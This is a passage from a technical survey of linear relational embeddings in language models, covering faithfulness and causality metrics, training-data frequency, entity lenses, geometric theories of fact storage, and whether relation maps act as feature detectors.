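Faithfulness only compares top answers. Suppose a model asked for the tense of a sentence gives "past" a probability of 0.6 and "present" 0.4, while a map gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both have "past" first, so they agree completely by this standard. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31

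The probes in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* minimise the divergence between their probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two are identical. For tense in Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was 0.02, so one affine map reproduced nearly the whole distribution over the three tenses. In Gemma-2-2B it was 0.23, although the probe's agreement with the model's top answers was also above 0.9.

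The researchers also trained a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, to match only Llama's top answers. On tense, it agreed with the model almost as often as the probe did (0.94 against 0.95), but its KL divergence was 0.76, worse than the 0.57 of a probe trained on shuffled hidden states. A map can therefore match most of the model's top answers and still misrepresent how confident the model is.

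The results also depended on the layer. Probes could already identify a sentence's language and tense in early layers, while truth was clearest in the middle layers, as was the difference between fact and opinion in Llama. Middle-layer agreement for identifying the language was 0.98 in Llama but only 0.62 in Gemma.

### Does the wording of the question matter?

Hernandez and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt hardly affects faithfulness. Across four prompts asking GPT-J for a country's capital, from "The capital of [country] is" to a full question, faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. Across three prompts asking for an occupation, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.46, a smaller difference than is typical between sets of examples.

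*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* found larger effects in some cases. When the researchers asked Gemma to identify a sentence's language, putting the instructions in Spanish or Italian lowered the probe's agreement by about 12.5 points compared with English or Chinese. In Llama, only Italian had a clear effect, of 6.7 points. In the truth task, they kept the instructions in English but changed the permitted answers from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No". Llama's scores barely changed, while Gemma's varied substantially in the early layers but were 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 at the middle layer.

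Hernandez and colleagues reworded an English prompt and kept the answers the same. The Italian instructions in the other study also change the answers, since the model has to choose between "Arabo" and "Bulgaro" instead of "Arabic" and "Bulgarian". Hernandez and colleagues also included only facts that the model got right, so its answers had to be the same under every wording. The probes in the other study had to match all of the model's answers, including mistakes, which can change with the instructions. The studies are most comparable for English wording at a middle layer, where both found little effect.

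Both also estimated a new map for each wording. The results show that a good map usually exists however the question is worded, but not that it is the same map each time. Testing that would require estimating a map with one wording and checking it against the model's answers under another.

### When is a high faithfulness score misleading?

Since only the first token counts, different answers that share it can't be told apart. In the dataset's relation between people and their universities, the names of the 69 universities start with only 37 different GPT-J tokens, largely because many begin with "University". In the relation between people and their fathers, the 968 fathers' names start with 400 different tokens. Most relations are much less affected, and in 26 of them every answer has its own first token.

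In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always gave this token would score about 0.59, the same faithfulness the study reports for the relation. The relations for presidents' birth and election years first scored 1.000 because both the map and the model gave a bare space as the first token. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.79.

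Even when whole answers are compared, a map can do well by always giving the most common one. Hernandez and colleagues compared their maps with random guessing, which is easier to beat. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, excluded the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. GPT-J was right about roughly 800 of the 947 landmarks, so at least two thirds of those must be in Antarctica. Always answering "Antarctica" would therefore have beaten the map's faithfulness of 0.56.

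This does not explain the results as a whole. The maps for GPT-J did far worse when reduced to their constant terms. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, using maps fitted by regression for 28 relations in four newer models. Average faithfulness was between 0.53 and 0.56, while always giving the model's most common answer scored about 0.20. They warn that default answers can inflate faithfulness, but their maps clearly do much more than reproduce those answers.

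The score also depends on which subjects are tested. The GPT-J score for capitals comes from only 24 countries, eight of which serve as examples in each trial. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, many of them less prominent countries. OLMo-3-7B named all 22 capitals correctly, but the map got only 12 right. It was correct for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset and 5 of the 13 new ones. Some of its wrong answers were cities strongly connected to the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. A few errors came from the scoring, which counted "Delhi" as wrong because the expected answer was "New Delhi".

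A high score is more convincing when a relation has many answers with different first tokens, because a map that always gave the same answer would score poorly. For GPT-J, the 57 comparatives all have different first tokens, and the map matched the model on 98% of them. One affine map can evidently replace the remaining layers on these words, at least for choosing the top token.

### Why is causality higher than faithfulness?

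In GPT-J, the maps scored higher on causality (changing the model's answers) than on faithfulness (predicting them) for every relation except comparatives and constellations. For currencies, causality was 0.98 and faithfulness was 0.58.

Part of the explanation is that an edit can work with a less accurate map than a prediction needs. To predict an answer, the map has to replace all the remaining layers, and its matrix, constant and scale must be about right. An edit uses only the inverted matrix, and the model's layers then compute the answer from the new state. If the edit moves the state roughly in the right direction, those layers may still produce the intended answer.

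The settings also favour causality. Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation's layer and rank for the highest causality and reported faithfulness at the same settings, so faithfulness might have been higher at another layer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* favours faithfulness instead, because it chose among 36 combinations of layer and β for the best faithfulness on the same subjects it reported. Merullo and colleagues chose β separately for each relation. These differences make it hard to compare exact scores between studies.

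The choices of β, layer and rank also affect how closely the two scores agree. Hernandez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 across relations in GPT-J, but they chose β to maximize the agreement. With β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. When they chose the layer and rank to maximize faithfulness instead, it was 0.74. The scores are clearly related, but one can't safely be used in place of the other.

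Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because faithfulness can be high when a model keeps repeating one token, as models often do early in training. They treat a relation as almost perfectly linear when its causality is above 0.9. The currency relation in GPT-J easily meets this threshold, even though its map predicts the wrong token for about 40% of countries.

High causality is good evidence that the later layers respond to the directions in the matrix, but the score only measures whether the new answer ranks first. Replacing the whole state for Miles Davis with the state for Cat Stevens would also score well, although it could change Davis's birthplace along with his instrument. To find out whether an edit changes only one relation, researchers would have to ask the edited model about the others too.

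## Why are some relations close to linear and others not?

In GPT-J, a single affine map per relation reproduces nearly all comparative adjectives but almost no names of companies' chief executives. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training text, in the information already encoded in the subject's representation, and in how networks store facts. Most of their evidence is correlational and comes from a few dozen relations that differ in many ways.

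### How often do subject and object appear together?

Merullo and colleagues tested whether a relation becomes linear once its facts have appeared often enough in training. They used OLMo, a family of models released with their training text and tools to reconstruct its order during training. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence, a fixed-length stretch of text. The count includes sequences that mention both without stating the fact. They did not have the exact sequences for GPT-J, so they counted how often both appeared in the same document.

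They estimated maps at eight stages of OLMo's training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. A relation's causality rose with the average number of co-occurrences per fact, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59) were weaker. Causality averaged more than 0.9 above a threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer, but three models are too few to tell. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, were already very likely to have good maps. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps, so a high count looks more like a sufficient condition than a necessary one.

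Models also tend to be most accurate on frequent facts, so linearity might be a by-product of accuracy. In the fully trained OLMo models, a relation's causality and the model's accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average. The clearest exception is the relation between stars and constellations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The relation between products and the companies that make them is also infrequent and has a similar gap. Merullo and colleagues do not establish how the model recalls these facts. Some star names may reveal the answer, as "rho01 Cnc" contains the standard abbreviation for Cancer. Causality can also exceed accuracy during training. For the country a food comes from, causality reached 65% while accuracy was still 42%.

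How linearly a model represents a relation helps predict how well it will generalize from new training that depends on that relation. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each answer of a known relation an arbitrary new label. For example, they labeled every place in Europe "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They trained models on the labels of some places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on others. Across 70 relations, a model's success on new subjects correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear classifier had predicted the true answers from its hidden states before this training. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the model's accuracy on the original relation, the frequency of the subjects in training text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. Their classifier is not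 a Jacobian map, but the result makes it unlikely that linearity just measures how well a model knows a relation.

If frequency and linearity are closely linked, a map's quality should help to estimate how often a name appeared in a model's training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model on OLMo's maps and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of object frequency were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used only the language model's accuracy and answer probabilities, and 31% for always guessing the average. The advantage was smaller when they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, at 49% against 41% for both alternatives. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

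None of this establishes that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require retraining models on altered text, which Merullo and colleagues ruled out because of the cost. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was only 0.42. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure for these relations, since a text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history". Frequency doesn't even fully determine whether a model learns a fact. In *LMEnt* (2025), models learned some facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times in a stretch of training and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

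Lu and colleagues interpret the link differently, suggesting that linear relations are easier to learn from few examples. Among the questions their models answered, accuracy was higher for more linear relations. If they are right, linearity would help explain which rare facts a model learns. The constellation relation fits this interpretation poorly, because OLMo-7B learned it even though it had few co-occurrences and a linear map approximated it poorly.

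### Reading a subject without naming the relation

A second explanation is that a map works well when the subject's hidden state already points strongly to the answer, before the text mentions any relation. To test this, researchers adapted the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens lists the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, it uses an average over texts and positions:

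J = mean of ∂(last-layer state at position t′) / ∂(hidden state at position t), with t′ at or after t

The researchers read a hidden state h by computing Jh, then applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding. The basic lens can return only single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

The entity lens, from *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, applies the same idea to one type of entity. For countries, the researchers put several reference countries into the neutral prompt "[country] is known for" and compute a Jacobian Jᵢ at each one's state sᵢ. They then read another country's state, s, in one of two ways:

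noncontrastive lens = mean of Jᵢs

contrastive lens = mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The contrastive version removes what the reference countries share with the subject. For Russia, it should favour words such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe".

| | LRE | Jacobian lens | Entity lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts used for the Jacobians | Prompts about one relation | A thousand varied texts | One neutral prompt with entities of one type |
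| Input | State at the subject's last token | State at any token | State at the subject's last token |
| Output | State that predicts the object | States at the same and all later positions | State that predicts the next word after the neutral prompt |
| Constant term and β | Yes | No | No |

The study's main test used OLMo-3-7B and 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. For each subject, the researchers took the model's own answer to the relation's question and looked up its rank in the entity lens's output. The median rank out of the entire vocabulary was about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for chief executives. Across the 28 relations, the contrastive lens's score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LRE, even though the lens used one fixed layer and no information about the relation or its objects. The researchers conclude that linear decodability depends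 largely on what the subject's state already contains.

No single type of subject accounts for the correlation between faithfulness and the lens's score. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when each type was left out in turn, including the eleven relations about people. The fact that some answers are common words does not explain it either. The model's general tendency to produce the answer tokens predicted neither faithfulness nor the lens's score, and removing its effect left the correlation at 0.76.

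The researchers also compared the lens with the model's free-form text. They had the model continue two openings, including "[subject] is best known for", and recorded whether the correct object appeared. The text included the correct country for 96% of cities, the father for 11% of people and the archenemy for 6% of superheroes. Across 14 relations, this rate had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the correct object in its top five.

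Other results are a reason for more caution. In six further models, the entity lens's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the subject's state and needs no Jacobian, did better than the entity lens in GPT-J (0.47 against 0.43) and Qwen3 8B (0.79 against 0.66). This still supports the idea that the subject's state matters, but the entity lens is not always the best way to measure it. The correlation also depends on how the neutral prompt is written. In Qwen3 8B the original prompt gave only 0.34. After seeing this low figure, the researchers tried variations of the prompt, and adding a line break before it raised the correlation to 0.66.

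The choice of reference entities can also distort the contrastive lens's results. For French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when none of the eight reference people were French and 665 when all eight were, because the subtraction removed the answer. With the noncontrastive lens, which subtracts nothing, the corresponding ranks were 64 and 55. The noncontrastive lens's correlation with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B was 0.77, not reliably different from the contrastive lens's 0.74.

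The lens also predicts which relations have good maps much better than it predicts which facts a map gets right. Within a single relation, the correlation between the lens's rank for an answer and the LRE's rank had a median of only 0.24, and for some relations it was negative.

### Does the number of possible answers matter?

Object cardinality is the mean number of subjects that share one object. In these 28 relations, it ranges from 1.0 for fathers to 189 for the continents of landmarks. Higher cardinality means fewer possible answers, which should make the right one easier to predict with a map. Cardinality correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36), and controlling for it raised the lens's correlation slightly, to 0.76.

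Its influence is easier to see where the lens's prediction was far off. The median rank of the model's answer was about 4,400 for the position an athlete plays and 5,100 for a person's father, so the lens predicts similar faithfulness for the two, but the actual scores were 0.61 and 0.07. On average 68 athletes share each position, while almost every father in the dataset is the answer for only one person. The maps for mothers and chief executives also scored far below the lens's prediction.

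At the other extreme, the maps did better than predicted for a person's university, a landmark's continent and the gender suggested by a name. Few names are known chiefly for their gender, but the gender map only has to choose between two answers. For universities and continents, a map can do well just by giving the dominant answer, "University" or "Antarctica".

A relation can have a good linear map even when every subject has a different answer. Capitals have a cardinality of 1.0, and their map scored 0.88. However, the dataset has only 24 countries, and the lens ranks their capitals near the top. Parents and chief executives are also unique to their subjects, but they have hundreds of possible answers, which the lens ranks very low.

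Results from another kind of representation seem to conflict with the idea that high cardinality helps. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) covers GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and the language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT. One-to-one relations were the easiest to approximate linearly. Relations between word forms had no approximation error, while the relation between parts and wholes had a large error in all three.

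A relation can fail to be one-to-one in two ways, and separating them largely resolves the conflict. An affine map can give many subjects the same object, but it cannot give one subject several objects, such as the wheels and engine of a car. High object cardinality concerns only shared objects. The faithfulness metric also doesn't capture the difficulty of multiple objects, because the map only has to match the model's top-ranked answer.

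In the extreme case, a relation is linear because the model gives the same answer for every input. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* measures this with a score that approaches 1 when the model's output probabilities are nearly the same for every input. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.91 when asked whether sentences stated facts or opinions. A constant alone, with no matrix, would have reproduced most of its behaviour, so a good linear fit there would mean little.

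### Faults in the dataset

Some relations may look nonlinear because the model associates a subject's name with a different entity from the one in the dataset. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* calls this problem reference competition. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the entity lens's top token for him was the start of "whistleblower" or a similar word. The paper attributes this to a law firm called Thommessen that is known for work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top five included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit a Brazilian rabbi named Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced words about machining, because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. A failure on such a subject could come from identifying the wrong entity, even if the relation itself is linear.

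Another problem is that some objects start with the same token, such as "University". This affects more than a quarter of the distinct objects in 6 of the dataset's 47 relations. The share is highest, at 61%, for the relation between people and their mothers.

Details such as how years are scored can greatly affect a correlation over 28 relations. The lens's correlation with faithfulness rose from 0.42 to 0.74 after the researchers corrected two presidential relations in which a bare space had counted as the answer.

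### How could a network store facts so that relations are linear?

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a single-layer transformer that has to memorise R relations among N subjects. Each relation randomly pairs each subject with one answer, and all relations use the same pool of answers. Random pairs contain no pattern that would make them easier to memorise.

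In an earlier theory, each subject has a fixed random vector and the network's weights store the facts. The number of weights must then grow in proportion to the number of facts, which is N × R for N subjects and R relations. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a much smaller network is enough if the subject vectors can be learned. It needs vectors of 6R log N + 1 coordinates and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) whose width grows in proportion to R log N, so each doubling of the number of subjects adds a fixed number of coordinates. The total number of parameters remains similar because the table of subject vectors now stores the facts.

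The proof gives each subject vector a separate block of coordinates for each relation. Suppose the relations are "capital" and "language", and France's vector is (1, 0, 0, 1). The first two coordinates are the code for Paris, and the last two are the code for French. If the question is about the capital, the MLP can subtract 10 from the last two coordinates and replace negative numbers with zero. That leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), which contains only the code for Paris. If the question is about the language, the MLP does the same to the first two coordinates.

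For a given relation, the MLP keeps the same block for every subject. The step from subject to answer is then multiplication by one fixed matrix, so the relation is linear. The MLP is nonlinear only because it has to respond differently to different relations.

The researchers then trained such networks on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, without building in any blocks. With at least 128 coordinates, the networks memorised every fact, and each subject's vector was close to a sum, or superposition, of vectors for its answers. For each relation, a linear map fitted to some subjects gave nearly perfect answers for the others. The researchers also trained networks whose subject vectors stayed fixed at random values. These needed 512 coordinates to memorise every fact for 16 relations, and linear maps from their subject vectors did no better than chance. A network can therefore memorise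 a relation perfectly without encoding it linearly in the subject's vector.

To test whether the trained networks used the linear structure, the researchers edited a subject's hidden state to change its answer for one relation. The networks gave the new answer and mostly kept their answers for other relations. The researchers also froze the trained MLP, generated new random facts and calculated subject vectors that encoded them. The network recalled many of these facts without further training, so the MLP had learned a general way to select answers, not just how to look up particular ones.

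The networks' mistakes also fit this account. With 24 to 48 coordinates, too few for 16 relations, 78% to 84% of the errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. This is like answering "French" when asked for the capital of France.

The evidence is weaker for pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained affine maps from subject states in five models to the unembedding rows for the first tokens of the true answers. They scored the maps against the true answers rather than the models' own answers. On an established set of Wikipedia facts, limited to those the models knew, the maps ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time. Accuracy was highest in the later middle layers, which suggests that models build up much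 of this structure layer by layer. But the study did not edit the pretrained models' states, so it does not show that these models use a selector like the one in the small networks.

The theory explains why a relation can be linear, but it does not predict which relations will be. All the relations in its one-layer setting have the same number of answers, and Ravfogel and colleagues list frequency among the factors the theory omits. One possible link to real models is limited capacity. A model that cannot store every attribute in the subject's state may store common ones there and handle others differently, but Ravfogel and colleagues have not tested this.

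### Can two equivalent models differ in linearity?

Two models can give the same probabilities after every text and still have different hidden states. For example, a state of (1, 2) and a token's unembedding row of (3, 1) give a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If we double the first coordinate of every state and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding row, the vectors become (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and the score is still 5. If a relation were linear in only one of these models, its linearity would be a by-product of that model's coordinates.

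Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove when this cannot happen. Let f(s) be the last-layer state for a text s, and f(s, q) the state after adding a question q. They call the question linear if some matrix A and constant vector a satisfy

P f(s, q) = P (A f(s) + a) for every text s

Here P keeps only the directions that distinguish the relevant answers, such as the names of different languages.

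Changing coordinates preserves this property. If a second model multiplies every state by an invertible matrix M, then MAM⁻¹ and Ma replace the matrix A and the constant a. Equivalent models can differ only by such a change of coordinates if they have the same number of coordinates and, in at least one of them, the states and the differences between unembedding rows each span the whole space.

Some directions in the state may have no effect on the model's probabilities, and an equivalent model could have any values along these directions. For instance, it could replace a coordinate with its cube, and a linear map that read its answer from that coordinate would stop working. The theorem therefore requires that the directions the map reads and those it predicts affect the model's probabilities. Under this condition, linearity holds in every equivalent model or in none.

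This suggests that linearity comes from the probabilities a model has learned, not from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The differences found between Llama and Gemma are consistent with this, since the two models give different probabilities. But the theorem does not explain why a given set of probabilities leads to linear relations. It also requires two models to give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and it covers only last-layer states. An LRE usually starts from a middle layer, and two models with identical outputs could have quite different middle layers.

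Marconato and colleagues also find signs of another factor, possibly the architecture or the training method, that favours some equivalent models over others. In plots of real models' representations, differences between word vectors, such as "easy" to "easiest" and "lucky" to "luckiest", are parallel. Researchers regularly observe this pattern, although equivalent models need not share it across the whole space.

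### Which explanations are compatible?

Frequency, salience and storage geometry could be parts of one process. Seeing a subject and object together repeatedly could lead a model to store the object in the subject's state, and later layers can then select it with a nearly linear step. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* suggests part of this account. It proposes that early and middle layers look up attributes and add them to the subject's state, and that the geometric theory describes the selection that follows.

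The same study compares the entity lens with word counts from OLMo-3-7B's training text. The lens had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, compared with 0.57 for object frequency and 0.46 for co-occurrence. This is consistent with frequency affecting linearity by making an object salient, since a direct measure of salience should then be the better predictor. But the study does not control for these counts, so it does not establish whether the lens predicts anything that frequency misses. The 0.46 for co-occurrence is also hard to compare with the 0.82 from Merullo and colleagues, who measured causality in earlier models and counted co-occurrences within training sequences.

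Invented subjects pose a problem for an account based only on stored facts. Lu and colleagues asked four models about made-up people, places and things, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The more linear the relation, the more often the models gave an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, a model assigned a made-up star to Scorpius, an answer no stored fact could have supplied. Lu and colleagues propose that a linear relation has a shared structure that produces a plausible object for almost any subject. The models may also just fall back on common answers more readily for some relations, and the study's controls do not fully rule this out.

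Researchers disagree about whether linearity is a property of the relation or of the subject's state. The answer depends partly on whether the maps encode relations at all or only properties of the subject. The direction of the link between linearity and frequency is also unsettled. Lookup in the weights and storage in the subject's vector are competing explanations of how a network recalls a particular fact, but one model could use both, for different facts or in different layers. The causal evidence for the geometric account comes from one-layer networks trained on random facts, which lack the differences in frequency and number of answers that separate capitals from chief executives.

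## Do the maps encode relations or properties of the subject?

Suppose a map takes "nurse" to "woman" and "carpenter" to "man". The map may be specific to occupations, or it may extract gender information found in the hidden states of many kinds of words. In the second case, it should also work on university degrees and character traits. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* tested dozens of relations in this way and concluded that the maps mostly extract coarse properties, such as gender or country. If so, a relation's operator is closer to an ordinary feature than the word "relation" suggests.

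### Using a map on another relation's subjects

The researchers call their test cross-evaluation. They obtain a map for each relation, apply it to the subjects of every other relation, and record the scores in a table:

F(i, j) = share of relation j's subjects for which relation i's map gives the correct object

If every map were specific to its own relation, only the entries with i = j would be high. The researchers call the score faithfulness, although they train and score their maps on the true objects rather than the model's answers.

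In the original dataset of 47 relations, most GPT-J maps did best on their own relation and poorly on the rest, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation. Some of these overlaps have little to do with meaning. For example, the map for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

The researchers then built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. Groups of relations whose maps were largely interchangeable formed blocks in the table, and similar blocks appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

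| Block | Some of its relations | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gender associated with an occupation, a degree or a character trait | "Man" or "woman" |
| Country | Country of a landmark, country where a language is spoken | Names of countries |
| Antonym | Opposites of adjectives, opposites of nouns | Mostly different for each word |
| Identity | Maker of a computer chip, mathematician a theorem is named after | Words the map can copy from the subject |

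Each of the three gender maps scored about 0.65 on all three gender relations, and the map for occupations did better on character traits than the map for character traits did. The researchers infer that the maps respond to a property shared by different types of subject, not to the particular relation.

The gender scores are weak support for this. There are only two possible answers, so a map that always gave the more common one would score at least 0.5, and three maps that always gave "man" would be interchangeable. Each of these relations also has only 19 to 38 subjects. The country block is more convincing, because a map that always gave the same answer would score badly across many countries.

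Some of the expected blocks did not appear. The researchers had grouped several relations under "age", including the name for a young animal and the age associated with an occupation, but no map for one of these relations worked on another. The relations have different kinds of answers, such as "lamb" for a sheep and "young" for interns, so a shared concept was not enough for the maps to transfer. Gender split into two blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, athletes and other people. In the gender and country blocks, then, a "property" amounts to a set of possible answers that the maps can extract from certain types of subject.

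Property detection cannot explain the antonym block, however, because "hot" and "war" share no property that would give "cold" as the answer for one and "peace" for the other. A map that works on both adjectives and nouns is more general than either antonym relation in the dataset, but it still has to turn each word into a different one. The maps in the identity block also perform an operation, though a very simple one, copying. Cross-evaluation therefore shows that many maps are not specific to one relation, but this does not make them all property detectors.

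### Turning a map into one direction per answer

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, deliberately converted operators into features. They wanted a direction for each concept such as "located in France", so that the hidden state for Paris would score high along it and the state for Berlin would not. The usual method is to train a classifier on cities inside and outside France. They instead estimated an LRE for the relation between cities and countries and ran it backwards from each country, using the low-rank pseudoinverse W† that Hernandez and colleagues used for edits:

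v = mean of W†(o − b), rescaled to length 1

Here o is the state for an object, such as France, and the mean is over the training examples with that object, which gives one vector per country. To classify a new city, they take the dot product of its state with each vector and choose the country with the highest score. To make the model place Paris in Germany, they subtract the "France" vector from the city's state and add the "Germany" vector, at every layer.

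The modified method averaged over all the tokens of an object instead of using only the first, and read the object's state before the last layer. In Llama2-7b, the inverted maps classified 81% of new subjects correctly, compared with 73% for a support vector machine trained on the same states and 70% for averaging the states of each object's subjects. Edits with the inverted maps made the new answer more probable than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the support vector machine and 55% for averaging. The inverse worked best at a rank of around 200 out of a possible 4,096, so the useful part of a map occupies a small part of the space.

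These results show that features obtained from an operator can be better than features trained directly. Estimating the operator also seems to have combined information from different answers. When Chanin and colleagues estimated each map from a single example, accuracy was 0.69 if the example had a different object from the one they wanted a direction for, but only 0.31 if it had the same object. So a map estimated from a Japanese city can give a usable direction for France, as we would expect if one matrix works for the whole relation.

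Chanin and colleagues did not know why using the same object was so much worse. The algebra suggests one possible reason. With a single example, b = o₁ − Ws₁, so if o is also o₁, the formula gives

W†(o₁ − b) = W†Ws₁

This is just the part of that city's own state that W responds to, including whatever all cities have in common. With a different object, the formula gives W†Ws₁ + W†(o − o₁), and the extra term contains the difference between the two countries.

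However, the conversion loses the ability to predict a country outside the training data, because each direction needs at least one example of its object. Chanin and colleagues also had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because no new subject shares an object with a training example. An operator and a set of features should differ most on these relations.

### When is a map just a set of feature detectors?

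Leaving normalisation aside, the score of an answer o with the unembedding row uₒ is

uₒ · (βWs + b) = dₒ · s + cₒ, with dₒ = βWᵀuₒ and cₒ = uₒ · b

The right-hand side is a feature detector. It measures the strength of the subject's state along one direction, dₒ, and adds a constant. So for any fixed list of answers, an affine map is equivalent to a bank of detectors, one per answer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* defines its linear property directly in terms of such a bank, with one weight vector and one constant for each permitted answer and a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities:

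p(o given s) = exp(dₒ · s + cₒ) / sum of exp(dₐ · s + cₐ) over all permitted answers a

With two answers, such as "woman" (w) and "man" (m), only the difference between the scores matters:

p(woman given s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_w − d_m) · s − (c_w − c_m)))

The gender map reduces to one direction and one threshold, so calling it an operator adds nothing to saying that the model has a gender feature.

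Conversely, if we start with separate detectors for k answers, we can find a W and b that reproduce them all, provided that the k unembedding rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is a mild condition for a few answers in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A good affine fit for the five sports in the original dataset therefore shows that five detectors work, but not that they have anything in common.

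The difference appears when a map has to give answers that were not among its examples. In the small example used earlier to explain edits, with β = 1, W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and b is (0, 0.5). The unembedding row for Paris is (1, 0) and the row for Tokyo is (0, 1), so

d(Paris) = (2, 0), c(Paris) = 0

d(Tokyo) = (0, 1), c(Tokyo) = 0.5

Now suppose the vocabulary also contains Nairobi, with the row (1, 1). The same W and b give it the detector (2, 1) with the constant 0.5. A bank of detectors fitted separately to Paris and Tokyo would have none for Nairobi. The operator is a rule for producing detectors from unembedding rows, so claiming that a relation has an operator means claiming that this rule gives the right detectors for new answers.

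The rule is also restrictive when there are many answers. If W has rank 200, all the vectors dₒ lie in the same 200-dimensional space, however many answers there are, whereas a thousand separately fitted detectors would not have to. With only three or four answers, a map of rank 200 can accommodate any set of detectors, so the restriction is not informative.

Several of the maps in the earlier sections pass the test of new answers, and a handful of detectors cannot explain their results. GPT-J's map for comparatives came from eight adjectives, and the relation has 57 different answers, so at least 49 were absent from the examples. The map still matched the model 98% of the time. For capitals, every test country had a new answer, and the map scored 0.88. For word forms more generally, Xia and Kalita found that multiplying by the matrix alone was enough, while adding a constant vector failed.

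Copying could explain part of the maps' success with word forms, since a comparative can begin with the same token as its adjective. It cannot explain their success with capitals, or with plurals that form a single token different from the singular. But the number of answers alone does not determine which relations are operators. The map from people to their fathers fails, even though that relation has hundreds of answers.

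### One network for many relations

Storing a full matrix for each relation is wasteful because some maps are interchangeable. For GPT-J, 47 matrices with 4,096 rows and columns contain about 788 million numbers. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* replaces them with a small network that takes a vector for a relation and produces that relation's matrix. The network's core is an order-3 tensor, a block of numbers with three indices, one each for the subject, the relation and the object.

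With eight coordinates on the relation side, the calculation is

W = Pₒ (c₁M₁ + … + c₈M₈) Pₛ

Pₛ reduces the subject's 4,096 coordinates to fewer, such as 100. M₁ to M₈ are slices of the tensor, each a 100 × 100 matrix in this example, and Pₒ expands the result back to 4,096 coordinates. All relations share Pₛ, Pₒ and M₁ to M₈. They differ only in the weights c₁ to c₈ used to mix the eight matrices, which the network computes by multiplying the relation's vector by another matrix. To include the constant b, the researchers add a coordinate fixed at 1 to every subject, as Bordes and colleagues had described for knowledge graphs.

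At these sizes, Pₛ and Pₒ have 409,600 entries each, the matrix for the weights has 32,768, and the tensor has 80,000. The total is 931,968, about 0.12% of the original.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41, and higher than low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation. The comparison with the Jacobian maps is uneven, because each network learned from the whole dataset and each map from eight examples. Part of the networks' scores may also come from memorised pairs. A stricter test held out a quarter of the pairs in each of the 79 relations. The network in this test had an average accuracy of 0.42, against 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer. It did better than guessing in 49 relations, the same in 8 and worse in 22.

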